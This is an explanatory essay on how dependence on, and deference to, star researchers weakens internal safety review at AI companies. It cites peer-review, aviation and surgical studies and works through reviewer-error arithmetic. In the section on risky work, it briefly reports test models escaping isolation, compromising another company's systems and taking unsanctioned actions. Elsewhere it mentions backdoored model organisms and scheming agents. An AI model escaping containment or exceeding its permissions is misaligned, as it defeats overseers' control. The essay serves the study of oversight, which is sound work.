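# Key-person dependence and deference to star researchers in AI safety oversight

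## What is key-person dependence, and why does it matter for the review of risky AI work?

Key-person dependence means that an organisation cannot do a task properly without one particular person. In AI safety, that task is internal review, the organisation's own check on whether risky work may start, continue or lead to a release. A related problem is deference, accepting someone's judgement because of who they are, without checking their reasons. The two tend to occur together, since the person an organisation cannot replace is often the one colleagues are least inclined to question.

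Suppose a researcher at an AI company has spent a year learning how to train models that conceal what they can do. She wants to repeat the experiment on a much larger model, and the company asks three colleagues to review the plan. They read her description of the experiment, her estimate of the danger and her account of the isolated computers the model will run on. One of them asks whether a more capable model might escape. She says it won't, for a reason that depends on details of a training method she invented and none of them has used. They approve the plan. She may well be right, but their approval provides almost no independent check on her judgment. If she takes another job with the experiment half finished, they will have no way to tell whether it should continue.

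### Deference and informed trust

No reviewer can check everything, so some trust is unavoidable. Trust is informed when the reviewer has reasons that bear on the question, for example, because the researcher's earlier predictions about similar models came true or a colleague repeated part of the experiment and got the same result. A reviewer who defers relies on the researcher's reputation instead. A rough way to tell informed trust from deference is to ask whether the reviewers would have accepted the same argument from a newcomer, and whether they could name a finding that would have made them reject it.

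A star researcher is someone whose reputation, results or funding make them unusually valuable to their institution. A star need not be a key person, since a famous scientist may run a team in which ten others could explain the work. A key person may also be little known, such as the one engineer who understands how a test environment keeps a model off the internet. The problem is worst when the same person is both a star and a key person.

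Letting the expert decide can be sound practice. *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations* (2018) summarises research on "high-reliability organisations", which operate hazardous technology while avoiding accidents. These organisations empower every team member to make decisions within their expertise. They also maintain a wide mix of expertise, so that any odd event gets several interpretations. The researcher in the example has the expertise, but no one else at her company can offer a second interpretation.

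One proposal is to let others inspect how well a decision-maker understands the matter being decided. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) sets out a method for this and tries it in a role-played exercise about a fictional company, RobotCorp, which builds robots that work alongside people and wants an AI coding agent to write their software. The risk studied is that the agent might scheme, meaning that it might pursue its own aims while hiding them. A reviewer who had to write down what she understood herself and what she was accepting from the project's author would at least discover how much she was relying on the author. However, a role-played exercise can't show how well the method would work with an impatient star researcher at a real company.

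### What counts as risky work

Frontier AI companies, which develop the most capable general-purpose models, do several kinds of work that can cause harm before any product reaches the public. One is testing models for dangerous capabilities, for instance by asking them to break into computer systems with some of the usual safeguards off. These tests can themselves do damage. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes an internal test in which the company's models got past the controls meant to isolate them and compromised systems at Hugging Face, another AI company. Fortune (2026) reports that models under internal test at Anthropic have also taken unsanctioned actions in the real world.

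Researchers also give models harmful traits on purpose. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) compares these "model organisms" to mice in which medical researchers induce a disease to test treatments. A typical one has a hidden backdoor that makes it misbehave only when it meets a particular trigger, and researchers test whether their safety methods can find the fault. The person who built the model knows best what the fault is and how far it might spread, so the work is hard to review without them.

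Very large training runs belong on the list because a model may acquire abilities during training that nobody has yet examined. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that structured safety documentation should come before anyone continues a frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for what it does. Staff use of unreleased models also belongs on the list. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use revealed unwanted behaviour that earlier tests had missed, and that the company paused access as a result.

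OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. Nearly all the work described above happens in the first two stages, which customers, journalists and regulators see least. The people who understand an experiment well enough to judge it are mostly the people running it.

### Who does what in a review

The simplest review has five roles. The project lead (in universities, the principal investigator) proposes the work. Someone supplies evidence, such as test results, a description of the containment and an estimate of possible harm. Reviewers examine that evidence and make a recommendation. A decision-maker, usually an executive, approves or refuses the work. Someone who thinks the decision is wrong can appeal, perhaps to the board or through a staff channel like the one in OpenAI's (2026) policy on raising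 concerns.

In real organisations these roles overlap, and outsiders can't always tell who fills them. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), for instance, found it unclear which body inside Google DeepMind can halt a deployment independently of the executives. The overlap matters most when the project lead also supplies the evidence. In the example, the researcher proposes the experiment and writes every document the reviewers read. In effect she also makes the decision, because the reviewers have nothing to check her view against.

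A reviewer is independent when the project lead has no influence over the reviewer's career, evidence or conclusions. A company can partly protect reviewers' careers by having them report to a different manager. Independent evidence takes more work, because somebody has to run a test that the project lead didn't design.

More reviewers won't make up for missing evidence. If each of three reviewers has a one-in-five chance of overlooking a flaw, and they work separately and from separate evidence, the chance that all three overlook it is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008, or one in 125. If all three rely on the same mistaken memo, they will tend to miss the flaw together, and the chance rises back towards one in five. Statisticians call this correlated error.

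### Unchallenged, or gone

Key-person dependence can spoil a review even while the key person is there. The review may go ahead on schedule, with all its documents, without anyone testing the central claim. Some reviewers stay quiet because the person's standing has convinced them. Others have doubts but hold them back because of what safety researchers call an authority gradient, a difference in perceived rank that makes a junior person reluctant to challenge a senior one. In either case, the paperwork looks the same as it would if reviewers had asked hard questions and got good answers.

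After the key person leaves, the company may have nobody who can do the review. The remaining staff have the old approval, but they can't tell whether it still holds once someone enlarges the model or changes the test environment. They may not know which result would have made the departed researcher stop the work.

Deference makes this problem harder to notice in advance. As long as the project lead answers every question, the company doesn't find out that nobody else could. A company afraid of losing a researcher may also increase deference by offering more money, a bigger team and a grander title, all of which make the researcher harder to contradict. A second person who can run and explain the experiment helps with both problems, but such people are scarce at frontier companies and have other work to do.

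Both failures differ from plain overruling. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) draws lessons for AI from three cases, and in each, people inside the organisation raised concerns through the proper channels and were overruled. More willingness to challenge would not have been enough, because the decision-makers gave the challenge too little weight.

### Why AI is prone to both

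Few people can do frontier work, although nobody has a proper count. In Brookings' *Researchers United?*, a commentary from early 2025, a venture capitalist repeats one technologist's guess that "maybe 100 people" knew how to make a state-of-the-art model, and adds that the number had been growing. Mealha (2026), in *Million-dollar salaries, billion-dollar stakes*, puts it at perhaps a few hundred. Eight sources told Reuters, in a story carried by the Gulf Times, that the elite group numbered anywhere from a few dozen to around a thousand. These are guesses by people in the industry about who can build a frontier model. Judging whether an experiment is safe may take less skill, or a different skill. But fewer people still know a particular experiment from the inside, and there may be only one.

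*The economics of superstar AI researchers* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, gives rough pay figures of more than $30 million a year for the stars, about $1 million for most of their colleagues at the same companies and $50,000 for a postdoc. It explains that stars can earn thirty times as much as their colleagues without being thirty times better, because of what the economist Sherwin Rosen called the superstar effect. Small differences in ability lead to large differences in pay when one person's work reaches a huge market and several less able workers can't replace one better one. For example, a company might have enough computing power for ten large experiments at a time. A star might get useful insights from three of them and a very good researcher from two. Hiring more very good researchers doesn't help much, because they all end up with the same two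 insights, and the third is worth a fortune to a company with a billion users.

A reviewer can therefore infer little from a colleague's salary about how much more often the colleague is right, and even less about whether the colleague is right about safety, which isn't what the market pays for. The salary does give the company a motive to keep that colleague happy. The Brookings commentary calls the loss of staff "potentially fatal" for AI labs. Liang Wenfeng, founder of the Chinese company DeepSeek, has called keeping his team stable the biggest risk he faces, and perhaps the only big challenge. 万 (2026), in *年薪千万不如估值百亿，AI大神“看不上”大厂*, quotes him as adding that money and resources are not the problem. An executive who thinks this way has a reason to hesitate before refusing a star's experiment. This is an inference from incentives, and none of these sources describes an executive who hesitated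 for that reason.

Noam Shazeer, who co-led Google's Gemini models, and John Jumper, known for the protein-structure system AlphaFold, announced moves to rival companies within one week in June 2026 (Southern, *Google Loses Two Top AI Researchers To OpenAI & Anthropic*, 2026). According to ChinaTechNews' *Senior AI Talent Leaves China's Tech Giants in Wave of 100-Plus Moves* (2026), nearly 70 specialists left ByteDance's foundation-model team over about a year, roughly 30 of them for its competitor Tencent.

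Much of the knowledge is also secret. Epoch AI notes that top researchers know the results of expensive experiments that competitors haven't run. Companies guard these results, which shuts out outsiders who might otherwise give a second opinion. Outsiders can review what a company does publish. For example, Google DeepMind released a safety case (a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a stated setting) for the claim that a model was unable to scheme, and Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) reviewed it in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. Even so, they thank Mary Phuong, the safety case's lead author, for clarifying beforehand what its main claim was meant to be. A reader with only the document would not have had that clarification.

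The methods are also new. OpenAI says it is still building towards full safety cases for training, and doubts that they can easily be as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings its own complications. When a field has no settled test, the person who devised the test is usually also the authority on whether it is any good. Some of the most prized skill is intuitive, which makes it hard to write down and hard for a reviewer to examine. Epoch AI mentions "yolo runs", training runs in which a researcher makes many ambitious changes at once by intuition, where most people would need to try them one by one.

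### What evidence there is

Most of the evidence on these failures comes from other fields. Experiments have isolated the effect of reputation by showing reviewers the same paper under a famous name and under an obscure one, but the reviewers were judging the paper's merit, not a project's danger. Inquiries into research misconduct give the most complete account of what people in one institution knew and when they spoke up. But institutions don't open inquiries into projects that went well, so these records can't show how often deference did no harm. Studies of ethics and biosafety committees show how people routinely review their colleagues' work. The published policies of AI companies deal directly with AI work, but they mostly show who has formal authority.

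No published study appears to have measured deference inside an AI company. The closest attempt is an anonymous survey of staff at six frontier companies, run by Coventry University and AIWI, a non-profit that works on protections for AI employees. It covers what keeps staff from speaking up and how their employers evaluate concerns. No results seem to be public yet. They will describe only staff who volunteered to respond, and may miss the most complete deference, in which a star researcher has sincerely convinced a reviewer, who then has no concern to report. Such research also meets resistance. AIWI told Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* that one AI company had sent it a cease-and-desist letter over a campaign that asked employees about internal whistleblowing channels.

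Other work is relevant but doesn't address the question directly. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) cites a 2024 ethnography by Ahmed and colleagues, which found that the AI safety community relies heavily on trust and reputation. That finding is suggestive, but the ethnographers studied forums, forecasting platforms and prize competitions, not company review meetings. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) included interviews with current and former scientists at frontier companies. This shows that such people will talk to researchers if promised anonymity, but the interviews were mainly about automating AI research. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, 75% for its "speak-up culture", but it based the score on promises in a published document, so the score doesn't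 show whether anyone at xAI speaks up.

Insiders' public complaints haven't settled the question either. David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, left in 2026 and blamed the company's culture. According to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026), he objected that rushing from launch to launch leaves too little room for care, which is a complaint about pace. Outside assessors may come closer to an answer. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that four organisations would work inside the company. The protocol provides for discussions with employees, although the stated subjects are the alignment of models, safeguards and monitoring.

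The International Atomic Energy Agency assesses the safety culture of nuclear facilities, including leaders' commitment to safety, how staff report risks and how well they understand them. *Affirmative safety* (2024) suggests that AI developers could have to produce similar evidence or score well enough in an independent assessment. An assessor could ask each reviewer when they last rejected a senior colleague's project, and what they checked for themselves when they last approved one.

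## Does a person's reputation change how others judge their work?

Reviewers tend to judge the same work more favorably when it carries a famous name. The clearest experiment used a finance paper by two authors at the same institute. Vernon Smith had won the 2002 Nobel prize in economics and had about 54,000 citations. Sabiou Inoua was an early-career researcher with 42. In *Nobel and novice*, Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022) sent the paper to reviewers through the journal where the pair had submitted it. Some reviewers saw only Smith's name on the manuscript, some only Inoua's, and some no name. The invitation to these reviewers named no author, so the name couldn't affect who agreed to take part. The three groups sent in 313 reports.

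| Name on the manuscript | Recommended rejection | Recommended acceptance or minor revision |
|---|---|---|
| Inoua (little known) | 65.4% | 9.9% |
| None | 48.2% | 23.6% |
| Smith (Nobel laureate) | 22.6% | 58.8% |

Reviewers who saw Smith's name also gave the paper higher marks for whether the data supported its conclusions, a judgment close to the one a safety reviewer has to make. Seeing his name affected experienced reviewers about as much as inexperienced ones.

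The gap of 43 percentage points comes from one paper and one laureate, so it isn't a general measure of how much fame helps. Few AI researchers stand as far above their reviewers in reputation as Smith did. But about 17 of those points came from a penalty on the unknown author, which may matter for safety too, because the person who objects to a star's plan is often junior. If reputation leads colleagues to rate the plan higher and the objection lower, both effects favor the star.

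### Why a reviewer gives way

In the earlier example, the three colleagues who approve a researcher's plan to train a larger model that conceals its abilities may have different reasons for doing so. One may believe her because she is famous for this kind of work and he assumes the plan is better than it looks. Another may have doubts but fear her, since her opinion counts when the company decides on promotions. The third may need her because his own project runs on her code. Any of them may also assume that someone else has already checked the computers that are supposed to contain the model.

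Huber and colleagues came close to isolating the effect of reviewers' beliefs about Smith's work. The reviewers were anonymous, so they had nothing to fear from Smith and couldn't win his favour with a kind report, and few of them are likely to have known him personally. The researchers conclude that reviewers, consciously or not, assumed that a paper by Smith must be good.

In *What Do Blind Evaluations Reveal?*, Uchida (2025) studied a neuroscience conference where each of 657 submissions was randomly assigned to two reviewers who saw the authors' names and two who didn't. Reviewers who saw names scored papers by established researchers nearly a quarter of a standard deviation above papers by students. Among reviewers who didn't see names, the gap was more than 60% smaller. In a second experiment at the same conference, Uchida asked reviewers to predict how each paper would fare and how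 good a talk its author would give. Mistaken beliefs about the papers' quality explained some of the gap, but expectations about other things, especially the talk, explained more.

A reviewer who wants a good talk for the conference is a little like a colleague who needs a star researcher, because both weigh what the person brings as well as the work. The comparison is loose, since a conference can find another speaker far more easily than a company can replace its only expert. I know of no experiment that isolates how depending on someone so hard to replace affects judgments of their work.

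### Testing it on many papers

Andrew Tomkins, Min Zhang and William Heavlin ran the best-known test of reputation's effect on peer review in computer science, at a web search conference where two of them chaired the programme (*Reviewer bias in single- versus double-blind peer review*, 2017). Each of 500 papers went to two reviewers who could see the authors' names and two who couldn't. The team counted an author as famous if they had at least three earlier papers at the conference and at least 100 papers overall. They estimate that a famous author multiplied the odds of a positive review by 1.63 when reviewers could see the name, which would raise a 20% chance to about 29%. The multiplier was 1.58 for an author from a top university and 2.10 for one from a top company.

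These numbers are less secure than they look. To compare papers of equal quality, the team used scores from reviewers who hadn't seen the names, but those reviewers agreed with one another only weakly (a correlation of 0.38). If famous authors do write better papers, such noisy scores will capture only part of the difference, and the rest may show up in the statistical test as an effect of fame. Stelmakh, Shah and Singh (2019), in *On Testing for Biases in Peer Review*, simulated unbiased reviews and found that, under plausible conditions, the test could report a bias half the time or more. They don't claim that the original finding is wrong. Reviewers also bid for the papers they wanted, so those who saw names may have chosen authors they already admired.

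Neither problem affects Huber and colleagues, who used a single manuscript, and Uchida avoided the bidding problem by assigning papers at random. *Blinded versus Unblinded Review* (Pleskac, Kyung and colleagues, 2025) compared the two systems on 530 conference submissions. Visible names helped papers with senior co-authors, as one would expect, but they also helped papers whose first author was a PhD student, which deference to status alone wouldn't explain. Only about 40% of the top-rated submissions under one system were also top-rated under the other. Pleskac told INFORMS (*Does Hiding Author Names Make Science Fairer?*, 2025) that the differences between individual reviewers were by far the strongest effect the team saw.

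### Kinder verdicts, or fewer faults found?

For safety, a famous name would do more harm if it stopped reviewers from noticing faults than if it only made their verdicts kinder. Kanu Okike, an orthopaedic surgeon, and his colleagues wrote a fake study of communication in the operating theatre, put five subtle errors in it and listed two past presidents of the American Academy of Orthopaedic Surgeons as its authors. An orthopaedics journal then sent it to reviewers, 62 of whom saw the names and 57 of whom didn't (Retraction Watch, *Reviewers may rate papers differently when blinded to authors' identities*, 2016). Of those who saw the names, 87% recommended acceptance, compared with 68% of the others (Medical Xpress, *Single-blind vs double-blind peer review and effect of author prestige*, 2016).

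Both groups found about the same number of errors, on average fewer than one of the five. So the names changed what reviewers recommended but had no visible effect on the number of errors they caught. With so few errors caught, though, a difference would have been hard to detect. Okike also pointed out that several earlier randomised trials in medicine had found no bias from visible names.

The experiment closest to work inside an AI company took place at Microsoft in late 2025. Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026), in *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases*, asked 447 of the company's engineers to review the same four pieces of code. A randomly assigned label gave the author's rank as either Level 1 or Principal, which is much more senior. Engineers rated the code 0.148 higher on a standardised scale, and the author's competence 0.178 higher, under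 the senior label. They also judged the code less secure under the junior label. These effects are small for such a large difference in rank, and the team hadn't registered its analysis in advance.

As in Okike's experiment, the label didn't change how much reviewers found to say. They left about as many comments on "senior" code as on "junior" code. (Comments are only a rough measure, since one may point out a serious bug and another may complain about a variable name.) If reputation mainly affects the verdict, asking reviewers to look harder at star researchers' work may not help much. A reviewer can spot a problem, write it down and still approve the plan because she trusts the star to deal with it.

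Reputation also seems to count for most when a decision is close, which is where a review committee spends most of its effort. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays for Open Review?*, studied more than 18,000 submissions to ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. Some authors had posted their papers online before the review began, so reviewers could find out who they were. Ratings rose with the authors' reputation in both groups, but somewhat more steeply for the papers posted early, and the difference was largest near the borderline for acceptance. In a separate analysis, *Bias at the Borderline* (2026) reports that borderline papers without an author from a top-25 institution were less likely to be accepted than others with the same scores. Neither result proves that the decisions were wrong, because prestige may partly reflect quality.

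Having an AI model review papers wouldn't necessarily remove the problem. Zhao and colleagues gave 600 of the submissions to five recent models and changed only a short description of the author. On a scale from 0 to 10, four of the five models rated the same paper 0.2 to 0.6 points higher when its author was described as a well-known senior researcher rather than a less established one.

### From judging to speaking up

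A reviewer who has reached the right conclusion still has to tell someone. The best-known experiment on this, published in 1966 by the psychiatrist Charles Hofling and his colleagues, took place in American hospitals. A man calling himself "Dr Smith" telephoned 22 nurses, each alone on a ward. None of them knew him. He asked each to give a patient 20 milligrams of a drug called Astroten, and said he would sign the order when he arrived. The label gave 10 milligrams as the maximum daily dose, and hospital rules forbade nurses to act on a telephone order like this. Twenty-one nurses set out to give the drug, which was actually a harmless placebo, before an observer stopped them. When the researchers described the situation to 12 other nurses, ten said they would refuse.

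It's hard to tell why the nurses in Hofling's experiment complied, although people often cite it as proof of blind obedience. About half said afterwards that they hadn't noticed the excessive dose, so they may have had no doubts to suppress. Others may have assumed that a doctor knew more about an unfamiliar drug than they did, or feared trouble if they refused. The experiment also tested only the effect of rank, because "Dr Smith" had no reputation.

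The result also depended on the conditions. In 1977 Steven Rank and Cardell Jacobson published a similar experiment in which the drug was Valium, which nurses knew well, the caller used the name of a real doctor at the hospital, and the nurses could talk to colleagues. Only two of 18 were ready to give the overdose. Since several conditions changed at once, nobody can say which made the difference. For an AI company, the most worrying possibility may be that it was the nurses' knowledge of the drug, because a reviewer judging a training method that only its inventor understands lacks that knowledge, as did the nurses who were told to give Astroten.

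### The authority gradient in the cockpit

Air Florida Flight 90 is an example of the harm an authority gradient can do. It took off from Washington in a snowstorm in January 1982. Ice had blocked a sensor, so the instruments overstated engine power. During the take-off run, the first officer, who was flying, told the captain more than once that the readings looked wrong. The captain answered that they were fine. The first officer said he didn't think so, but a few seconds later said that maybe they were. Neither man stopped the take-off. The aircraft hit a bridge and fell into the Potomac, and 78 people died.

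The first officer had the right information and mentioned it, but he didn't insist. When the gap in authority is large, a junior person tends to hint, and the senior person can dismiss the hint. Even with the cockpit recording, we can't tell whether he gave way because he feared a confrontation or because the captain had half convinced him.

In 1994 the US National Transportation Safety Board published a review of 37 US airline accidents from 1978 to 1990 in which it had found that crew errors played a part. In 31 of them, someone in the cockpit had failed to monitor or challenge another crew member's mistake. The captain was flying in more than 80% of the accidents, although captains and first officers normally take turns. One natural explanation is that first officers are more hesitant to correct captains than captains are to correct them.

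There are other possible explanations, such as captains taking the controls more often in bad weather, when accidents are more likely anyway. The Board also looked only at flights that ended in an accident, so its study can't show how often first officers stay silent on flights that land safely. The study gives good reason to believe that failures to challenge the captain are common in accidents where the crew made errors, but it doesn't measure how much danger the authority gradient adds. It also doesn't show whether first officers stay silent out of fear or because they believe the captain is right.

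### Silence in front of surgeons

Research on operating theatre staff relates more closely to the fear of questioning senior colleagues. In a survey published in 2000, Bryan Sexton, Eric Thomas and Robert Helmreich asked pilots and medical staff about hierarchies in which senior people aren't open to input from junior ones. Ninety-seven per cent of the pilots rejected such hierarchies, but only 55% of the consultant surgeons did. The survey recorded attitudes rather than how people behaved, and a surgeon who claims to welcome questions may still get irritated when asked one.

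In a small randomised trial published in 2014, Barzallo Salazar and colleagues had 55 medical students take part in a simulated operation with a senior surgeon, who either encouraged them to speak up or discouraged them from doing so. The surgeon later gave an instruction that was plainly a mistake. Among the encouraged students, 82% questioned it, compared with 30% of the discouraged students.

Both groups of students faced the same mistake from a surgeon of the same rank, so the difference probably comes from how they expected him to react. This is the best evidence here for an effect of fear alone, although a brusque surgeon may also seem more certain and therefore more believable. The participants were students in a simulation, whereas permanent staff have more confidence but also more to lose. The size of the effect is encouraging in one way, because a star's manner is easier to change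 than their reputation. Airlines and hospitals already use training and set procedures to make speaking up easier.

### When someone else has already checked

The last of the four reasons applies even when no star researcher is involved. In 2023 the psychologists Dietlind Cymek, Anna Truckenbrodt and Linda Onnasch published an experiment in which 42 people searched images of circuit boards for faults. Half worked alone, and the other half received boards that a robot had already inspected, with its findings marked. The robot missed five faults late in the task. People working alone found 4.2 of those five on average, and people working after the robot found 3.3. Both groups searched nearly all of each board and reported making a serious effort.

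Fear and need can't explain the result, because nobody fears a circuit-board robot or depends on it for a promotion. Belief in the robot's ability may still play a part, since it had done well up to then and the participants had some reason to rely on it. The result is uncomfortable because the second inspectors looked in the right places and still missed things. A safety reviewer who knows that a famous colleague has checked the containment plan might read every page and notice less. The same could happen when each of three reviewers counts on the other two, even if none has any special regard for the project lead.

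### Would the effect be larger inside an AI company?

Journal reviewers are usually anonymous strangers who lose little if they make a mistake. The people who review a risky AI experiment may know its author well, and their mistakes could do serious harm. Some of these differences should make deference stronger. Internal reviewers usually put their names to a decision, and the star may influence their pay, their access to computing power or the survival of their team. Experiments on manuscript review largely exclude fear of the author and dependence on them by design, so the results don't capture any deference these would add.

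A company also can't easily hide who proposed the work. In *Engineering Impacts of Anonymous Author Code Review*, Murphy-Hill, Dicker and colleagues hid code authors' names from 300 engineers at Google. In ordinary reviews, the engineers still guessed the author correctly 77% of the time. In a field where one person invented the method, the figure would presumably be close to 100%.

Other differences suggest that reputation may matter less among close colleagues. Butler and colleagues suggest that people rely on job titles when they have little other information, as their participants did. Close colleagues may remember the star's failed experiments as well as the published successes, and they can ask questions or request another test, which a journal reviewer can do only slowly, through an editor. In the Safety Board's study, 73% of the accidents for which it had records happened on the crew's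 first day of flying together, which hints that familiarity helps. But familiarity can also produce loyalty, and a crew's first day together is a poor model for a research team that has worked together for three years.

High stakes give reviewers a reason to check more carefully, because a mistake could be a disaster. But they also make a false alarm more damaging when it delays an expensive training run, and a real emergency leaves less time to argue. The first officer of Flight 90 stopped pressing his concern even though his own life was at stake.

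I suspect that belief in the star sways close colleagues who understand the work less than it swayed Huber's reviewers. Where the star controls the evidence or the reviewers' careers, fear and need probably more than make up the difference. Where reviewers have their own evidence and a separate boss, the total effect could well be smaller than in the manuscript experiments. All of this is conjecture. The experiments show that a name or a title can change people's verdict on identical work, and the surgical trial shows that a senior person's manner can silence a junior one. No one has yet given reviewers at an AI company the same safety case under two different names.

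## When is it reasonable to defer to the expert?

Deferring to an expert is often sensible. A project lead who has spent a year on a training method usually knows more about its dangers than a colleague who has spent an afternoon on it, and when the two disagree, the colleague is more likely to be wrong. The experiments on reputation don't show that reviewers should ignore who wrote something. If a laureate's papers are better on average than a newcomer's, the name is evidence of quality, and a reviewer who disregards it will make more mistakes.

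An example with invented numbers shows how strong this argument is. Suppose a star researcher's programme produces 1,000 proposals for risky experiments, and 100 have a serious flaw, such as containment that wouldn't hold. The star, who leads the project, checks them all. She endorses the 900 sound ones and rejects 80 of the flawed ones, but misses the flaw in the other 20 and endorses them too. So 20 of the 920 proposals she endorses are flawed, or about 2.2%.

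A reviewer who knows less than the lead might flag 70% of flawed proposals, but also 10% of sound ones. If he made the decisions instead of her, he would make 120 mistakes to her 20, letting through 30 flawed proposals and blocking 90 sound ones. If he could only veto proposals she had endorsed, he would stop 14 of the 20 flawed ones but also 90 sound ones, raising the total number of mistakes from 20 to 96. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the company should ignore him.

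There is some evidence that people defer too little. *Do We Follow Others When We Should?* (Weizsäcker, 2010) pooled 13 experiments in which each player had a private clue to the right answer and could see what earlier players had chosen. When the best move was to follow the others against their own clue, most players didn't. In these situations, players earned 53% of what they could have earned. The average player gave up her own clue only when the odds that it was wrong were above two to one, although anything better than even odds would have justified it. Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel (2012) dispute these estimates in a comment on the paper. The players were also deciding whether to follow strangers with no reputation and no power over them, so people who keep to their own opinions in a laboratory may well defer to a star researcher at work.

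### What one objection is worth

The argument for ignoring the reviewer relied on the assumption that blocking a sound experiment is as bad as running a flawed one. That assumption is usually false for dangerous work, and dropping it changes the answer.

Of the 920 endorsed proposals, the reviewer flags 14 flawed ones and 90 sound ones, so a flagged proposal has a 14 in 104 chance of being flawed, or about 13.5%. His objection makes a flaw six times as likely, but the lead is still probably right. If a second reviewer with the same error rates independently flags the same proposal, the chance rises to about 52%.

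Doctors face the same kind of choice when they have to decide whether to treat a patient who may not have the disease. Pauker and Kassirer worked out a rule for it in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980). As Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018) set it out in *The threshold model revisited*, the doctor should treat when the probability of disease is above

1 / (1 + B/H)

where B is the net benefit of treating someone who has the disease and H is the net harm of treating someone who doesn't. For a safety review, B is what the company gains by halting a flawed experiment and H is what it loses by halting a sound one. Suppose B is 20 times H. The threshold is then 1/21, or about 4.8%. An endorsed proposal that nobody has flagged is below it, at 2.2%, and the same proposal with one flag is well above it. The company should halt the experiment even though the expert is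 probably right, just as a doctor may start treating suspected meningitis before the test results come back.

If B is more than 45 times H, the threshold falls below 2.2%, and the lead's endorsement alone is never enough to go ahead. An experiment that could cause a catastrophe might well be in this range, although nobody can reliably put a number on it. Applied literally, the formula could then rule out almost everything, but halting an experiment needn't mean cancelling it. Pauker and Kassirer also allowed for the doctor to order another test before deciding. A week's pause to run a test is a much smaller loss than abandoning the project, so a weaker suspicion can justify it.

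The 13.5% figure applies when only one reviewer has looked at the proposal. If three have reviewed it independently and only one objects, the silence of the other two is also evidence, and the chance of a flaw falls to 1.7%, slightly lower than before the review. This assumes that the other two checked the proposal and would have voiced any objection. If each reviewer voices only half of their objections, the chance of a flaw after a single objection is 6.8%, which is above the 4.8% threshold. If the other two took the lead's word instead of checking, the chance is still 13.5%. A company that doesn't know how freely its reviewers speak can't safely dismiss an objection just because only one person made it.

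### How deference weakens a review

Suppose three such reviewers examine all 920 endorsed proposals, and any one of them can halt an experiment. If they work independently, all three miss a given flaw 2.7% of the time, so together they catch 97.3% of the flaws that got past the lead. Deference can reduce that figure in several ways.

| How the three reviewers work | Share of the lead's missed flaws they catch | Flawed proposals that get through (of 20) | Sound proposals they flag (of 900) |
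|---|---|---|---|
| Independently, and they voice every objection | 97.3% | 0.5 | 244 |
| Independently, but they voice only half their objections | 72.5% | 5.5 | 128 |
| All three rely on one shared check | 70% | 6 | 90 |
| Independently, but the lead's evidence hides half the flaws | 48.7% | 10.3 | 244 |

In the second row, each reviewer finds 70% of the flaws but mentions only half of those, or 35% of the total. The chance that none of the three reviewers mentions a particular flaw is therefore 0.65 × 0.65 × 0.65, or 27.5%. In the third row, two of the reviewers add nothing.

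The damage is greatest in the last row, where half of the flaws can't be detected from the documents the lead supplies. (The figure excludes cases in which a reviewer happens to object to such a proposal for an unrelated reason.) Even reviewers who are diligent, brave and independent of one another will miss more than half of the flaws, and adding a hundred more reviewers wouldn't raise the share caught above 50%. The lead needn't be dishonest, since she can't report a problem she hasn't noticed. Something similar happened at Duke University, where outside reviewers judged disputed cancer trials without seeing a key critique.

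Independent review also produces many false alarms. The three reviewers in the first row flag 27.1% of the sound proposals, or 12 to 13 false alarms for every flaw they catch. A company that has to halt more than a quarter of its good experiments will be tempted to ignore the reviewers. It could instead require two flags before halting an experiment. That would cut false alarms to 2.8% of sound proposals, but the reviewers would then stop only 78.4% of the flawed ones. Requiring one flag rather than two prevents about four more flawed experiments and halts about 219 more sound ones, so it is worthwhile only if running a flawed experiment is at least 58 times as bad as halting a sound one. If a halt means a few days of extra testing, that ratio is plausible for a dangerous experiment but unlikely for an ordinary one.

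These numbers probably overstate how many flaws reviewers catch. They assume that a reviewer catches 70% of the flaws the lead missed, but the flaws an expert misses are likely to be the difficult ones. If each reviewer catches only 30% of those, three independent reviewers together catch 65.7%, and a flag from a single reviewer raises the chance of a flaw to only 6.3%, which is still slightly above the 4.8% threshold.

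### The effective number of reviewers

Most real committees fall somewhere between full independence and a single shared check. A formula from survey statistics gives a rough idea of where. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, credits it to the statistician Leslie Kish. If n reviewers make errors whose average correlation is r, they carry about as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

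independent reviewers. When r is 0, their mistakes are unrelated and three reviewers count as three. When r is 1, they always make the same mistakes and count as one. With r = 0.8, three reviewers count as 3/2.6, or about 1.15.

An r of 0.8 would arise if the three reviewers in the example relied on one shared check four times out of five and did their own checks the rest of the time. They would catch about 75% of the flaws, much closer to the 70% that one reviewer catches than to the 97% that three independent reviewers catch. Adding more reviewers barely helps, because the effective number of independent reviewers can never exceed 1/r, which is 1.25 here. Clemen and Winkler (1985) had already shown, in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, that a set of dependent sources is worth only as much as some smaller number of independent ones.

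Measuring r for a human safety committee would take hundreds of decisions with known right answers, which no company has. Researchers can measure it for AI models, because a model can answer thousands of test questions. Kohli had nine models from seven model families judge how pairs of sentences relate, for instance whether one contradicts the other, and treated the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, so the nine were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. Independent judges with the same individual accuracy would have been unanimously wrong on about 0.02% of such questions.

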